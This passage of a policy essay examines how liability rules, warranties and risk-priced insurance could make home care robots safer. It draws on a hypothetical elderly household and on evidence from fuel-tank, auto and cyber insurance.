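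Joan's $1,000 policy is the kind that gets little attention, and a young robot maker's policy may not get much more. But Trout's argument about customers seems weaker for care robots than for power tools. A family can't see how often a robot misses a fall, and the person the robot hurts may not have chosen it, so the maker's insurer has more to correct.

### Whether liability itself makes products safer

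An insurer has no reason to press a maker to prevent losses for which the maker can't be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a Californian working group that had suggested relying on insurance without liability. If an American court upholds a contract limiting what the maker owes for a missed alarm, the insurer pays very little for Peter's hours on the floor, and a better fall detector earns the maker hardly any discount.

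In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell doubted that product liability does much good even where it applies. They argued that reputation and regulation already keep many widely sold products safe, that victims often have insurance, and that the legal system is very expensive for the compensation it delivers. They also cited studies that found product liability had little effect on safety. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that this evidence was too limited to support such a broad conclusion, and that making a company answer to the person it injured has value apart from deterrence.

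The case against liability is weakest for a new humanoid, because too few units have sold for it to have earned a reputation and no American agency has set a mandatory standard for it. Trout's survey of later economic models supports this. In those models, the less buyers can tell about how safe a product is, the further its maker tends to fall short on safety, and the more liability can help.

Cost remains a problem. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own insurance already covers. Users ultimately pay for both, and the extra cost of strict liability could exceed the gain in safety. This objection is stronger for Peter's hospital bill, which Medicare would largely pay, than for months of help at home.

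### What a warranty reveals and what it encourages

A warranty may help buyers identify reliable robots. Suppose a good maker's robots each have a 10 percent chance per year of needing a $1,500 repair, and a bad maker's have a 30 percent chance. A three-year warranty then costs the good maker an average of $450 per robot and the bad maker $1,350. If buyers will pay $800 more for a robot with a warranty, only the good maker profits by offering one.

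A warranty is not a useful signal of quality if the maker doesn't expect to be around to honour it, because offering one then costs a bad company almost nothing. Warranties also signal how often a robot will need repairs rather than how likely it is to injure someone, and a robot whose motors never burn out can still knock someone over.

George Priest offered a different explanation in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981). He argued that a warranty divides the work between maker and owner. The maker covers the failures it can prevent or repair most cheaply, and the owner takes care of the rest. On this view, excluding damage from a drink that Joan spills into the charger makes sense. Unitree's exclusion of falls on level ground is much harder to defend, since only the maker can improve the robot's balance.

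Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross (1985) studied the case in which both sides can be careless and neither can watch the other. If the maker pays the whole $1,500 for a broken knee joint, Joan has less reason to keep the robot off the stairs. If Joan pays, the maker has less reason to build a stronger knee. Under any split, such as $1,000 to $500, each bears only part of the cost. A motion log can ease the problem by recording whether the joint failed on the stairs or on the kitchen floor, so that the contract can treat the two cases differently.

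### A liability model for robots

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, extend the care model to an operator, a victim and a manufacturer. Under their rule, an operator who alone was careless pays for the accident, and a victim who alone was careless bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. They call this manufacturer residual liability. Its purpose is to make society's total cost as small as possible, after allowing for what people gain from the activity:

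(wz ÷ r) × p(x, y)L + wx + zy + r

Here x and y are the care taken by the operator and the victim, w and z are how much each does the risky activity, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Research spending divides the expected harm because a safer algorithm helps every time the robot runs.

For example, suppose wz × p × L equals 16, with money in millions of dollars, and the cost of human care is left out. Spending $4 million on research leaves $4 million of expected harm, for a total of $8 million. Spending either $2 million or $8 million brings the total to $10 million. A manufacturer that pays for accidents nobody else could have avoided therefore has a reason to spend $4 million.

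In the model, the rule leads operators and victims to take proper care and manufacturers to do enough research. It also makes dangerous robots more expensive, since their price has to cover the expected claims. But operators use robots too much, because those who are careful pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. A fee for each hour or task, equal to its expected harm, would correct this.

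Guerra and colleagues assume that a human operator has some control and that the victim is somebody else. Joan's household only partly fits these assumptions. Peter can't respond to the threat of losing compensation, so finding him careless would reduce his compensation without preventing a fall. If Joan was careless, the manufacturer would owe nothing and Peter would have to claim against his wife. EU law is more favorable to him, because her mistake generally doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective robot owes.

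The usage fee could also do harm. Joan might switch the robot off at night to save money, and Peter would lose his alarm. The model includes the operator's benefit from using the robot, but the alarm benefits Peter. The rule also doesn't work on a company that has closed. For old robots whose makers no longer exist, the paper suggests safety inspections and withdrawing approval from dangerous machines.

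The model draws on 2016 work on insuring robots by Andrea Bertolini and co-authors, who warned that machines replace some human errors with malfunctions and design limits. Insurers can count malfunctions such as burnt-out motors, but design limits are harder to insure because an insurer can't easily list the situations a robot has never encountered.

### Evidence from other kinds of insurance

The clearest evidence comes from petrol stations. Around 1989, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to pay for leaks from underground tanks and charged every tank owner the same small fee. Michigan's fund ran out of money, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

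Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied what happened next in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*. According to their Cato Institute summary, *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, leaks fell from 6.51 to 2.56 a year per 100 stations in Michigan, and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois, which kept its fund. The study estimates that the change cut the number of leaking tanks by more than 20 percent relative to the neighbouring states, or about 3,000 leaks over eight years. Unreported leaks probably don't explain the difference, because inspectors tested the sites and owners faced a fine of $11,000 per tank per day for failing to report a leak.

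All the owners in the study had some kind of cover, so it compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price. It doesn't show whether insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have, which is the evidence Ben-Shahar and Logue need. It is still a strong argument against a compensation fund that charges every robot maker the same levy. The study is hard to apply to robots mainly because an insurer can easily check a tank's age and wall thickness, but can't easily tell good walking software from bad until something goes wrong.

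Drivers also take more care when an insurer monitors their driving. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) summarises a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who used data on more than a million customers of an American insurer. Customers who agreed to a monitoring device made 30 percent fewer claims while it was in the car than afterwards. Because this compares the same group over time, safer drivers volunteering can't fully explain the difference. The result also suggests that much of the improvement disappeared once the device was removed.

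For a care robot, this result applies best to people who steer it, such as Claire with her headset or the maker's remote operators. An insurer's monitoring doesn't make software safer unless the maker uses the data to improve it. Families may also object to monitoring more than drivers do. The study estimated that drivers would pay an average of $93 to avoid it, and recording a bedroom is far more intrusive than recording braking.

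Workers' compensation gives some evidence on claims-based premiums. Ben-Shahar and Logue say that such premiums have made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. That fits the fracture arithmetic, since a large firm's claims are better evidence of how careful it is. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that American workplace deaths would rise by as much as a third without workers' compensation, but their estimate covers the whole system, not just the pricing. An employer can also lower its premium by discouraging claims, so deaths are a better measure of safety than minor injuries. But care robots will probably cause too few deaths for that measure to be useful.

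Cyber insurance is the least encouraging case. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes insurers that relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often got no discount. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came out in court.

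Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive, crediting nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. They may well have helped, but requiring a safeguard doesn't show that attacks fell, and this evidence includes no comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois.

Robot risks resemble cyber risks in that they involve changing software and secrecy, but some harms involving robots are easier to see. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving car crashes than with cyber risks, since crashes are hard to hide. A broken hip is also easy to see, though the robot's part in it may not be. A missed alarm is more like a cyber incident, because often only the maker can tell that the robot should have called for help.

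### Five ways care-robot cover could go wrong

A maker can cut its claims by making the robot do less. Suppose that, for every 1,000 homes, a robot causes two serious injuries a year and prevents five by fetching things that people would otherwise climb or bend for. If the maker halves the robot's activity, it causes one injury and prevents 2.5. Claims fall by half, but the homes have 1.5 more serious injuries a year. The maker might also remove fall detection, because it is harder to blame for a missed fall if the robot was never sold as able to detect one. An insurer should therefore judge the robot by all the injuries in the home, including those it had no part in, and give a discount for a working fall alarm.

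Owners may delay updates or leave a frail person alone, but insurance is probably a minor cause of either. Claire doesn't want her father to get hurt, whoever pays, and Trout notes that even people with full cover have a reason to protect themselves from losses money can't repair. But Claire would have to pay for a night carer, while Peter would be the one in pain. Charging more for the nights he spends alone would help with this. The easiest remedy for delayed updates is to install them automatically while the robot is charging, after the maker has tried them on a small group.

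Firms may hide incident data, and claims-based pricing gives them another reason to. The insurer could promise not to raise the premium for a near miss that the maker reports within a week, but charge heavily for one it discovers later. The fuel-tank fines worked alongside inspections, so the insurer would also need to check some robots' logs itself. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports for AI, because cyber insurers failed for two decades to collect good data. That seems right for care robots too, because a competitor's insurer could learn from one maker's accident.

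If a policy excludes injuries caused by AI, a safer model saves the insurer no money, so the insurer may have no reason to encourage one. Large makers may not need an insurer. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect vehicle manufacturers to be better placed than drivers to bear their own liability. A maker that can pay for every accident still has a good incentive to make its robots safe. A small maker with an AI exclusion is more worrying, because it can't pay for every accident and has no insurer inspecting its AI. Its insurer could offer to remove the exclusion once the robot passes agreed tests.

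| Problem | Remedy | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| The maker makes the robot do less | Discounts for working alarms and useful tasks | All falls and injuries in homes with the robot, compared with similar homes without it |
| The owner delays updates | Automatic installation, in stages | Share of robots with a critical fix after 14 days, and faults caused by updates |
| The family leaves a frail person alone | Higher premium for nights alone, and help finding a carer | Nights alone, and minutes from an alarm to a person's arrival |
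| The maker hides incidents | No surcharge for prompt reports, random log checks and penalties | Share of incidents found in the logs that the maker had already reported |
| Exclusions remove the insurer's interest | Cover for AI injuries after agreed tests | Share of robots with such cover, and design changes that insurers obtained before release |

Some of these measures can mislead on their own. For instance, a rise in reported incidents may be good news if the log checks show that makers used to hide them.

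### How many robots a fair test would need

Serious injuries are too rare for a trial to test any of these remedies soon. Joan's premium was based on a rate of two per 1,000 robot-years. A trial would need about 23,500 robot-years in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. Current sales of home care robots are far too low to supply that.

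Counting near misses would give an answer much sooner. If each robot has one sudden stop or stumble near a person every two years, and the remedy halves that rate, fewer than 100 robot-years in each group would be enough. The number would be several times higher if a few cluttered homes accounted for most of the near misses. Alarms are even easier to test, because a technician can lower a weighted dummy to the floor and time how long help takes to answer.

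An insurer could run such a trial by offering the new terms to a random half of its customers. Without random assignment, the most careful families would be the first to volunteer. The insurer should also define a near miss before the trial begins and keep the raw sensor data. Otherwise, a maker could halve its reported near misses with an update that changes only what the robot records.
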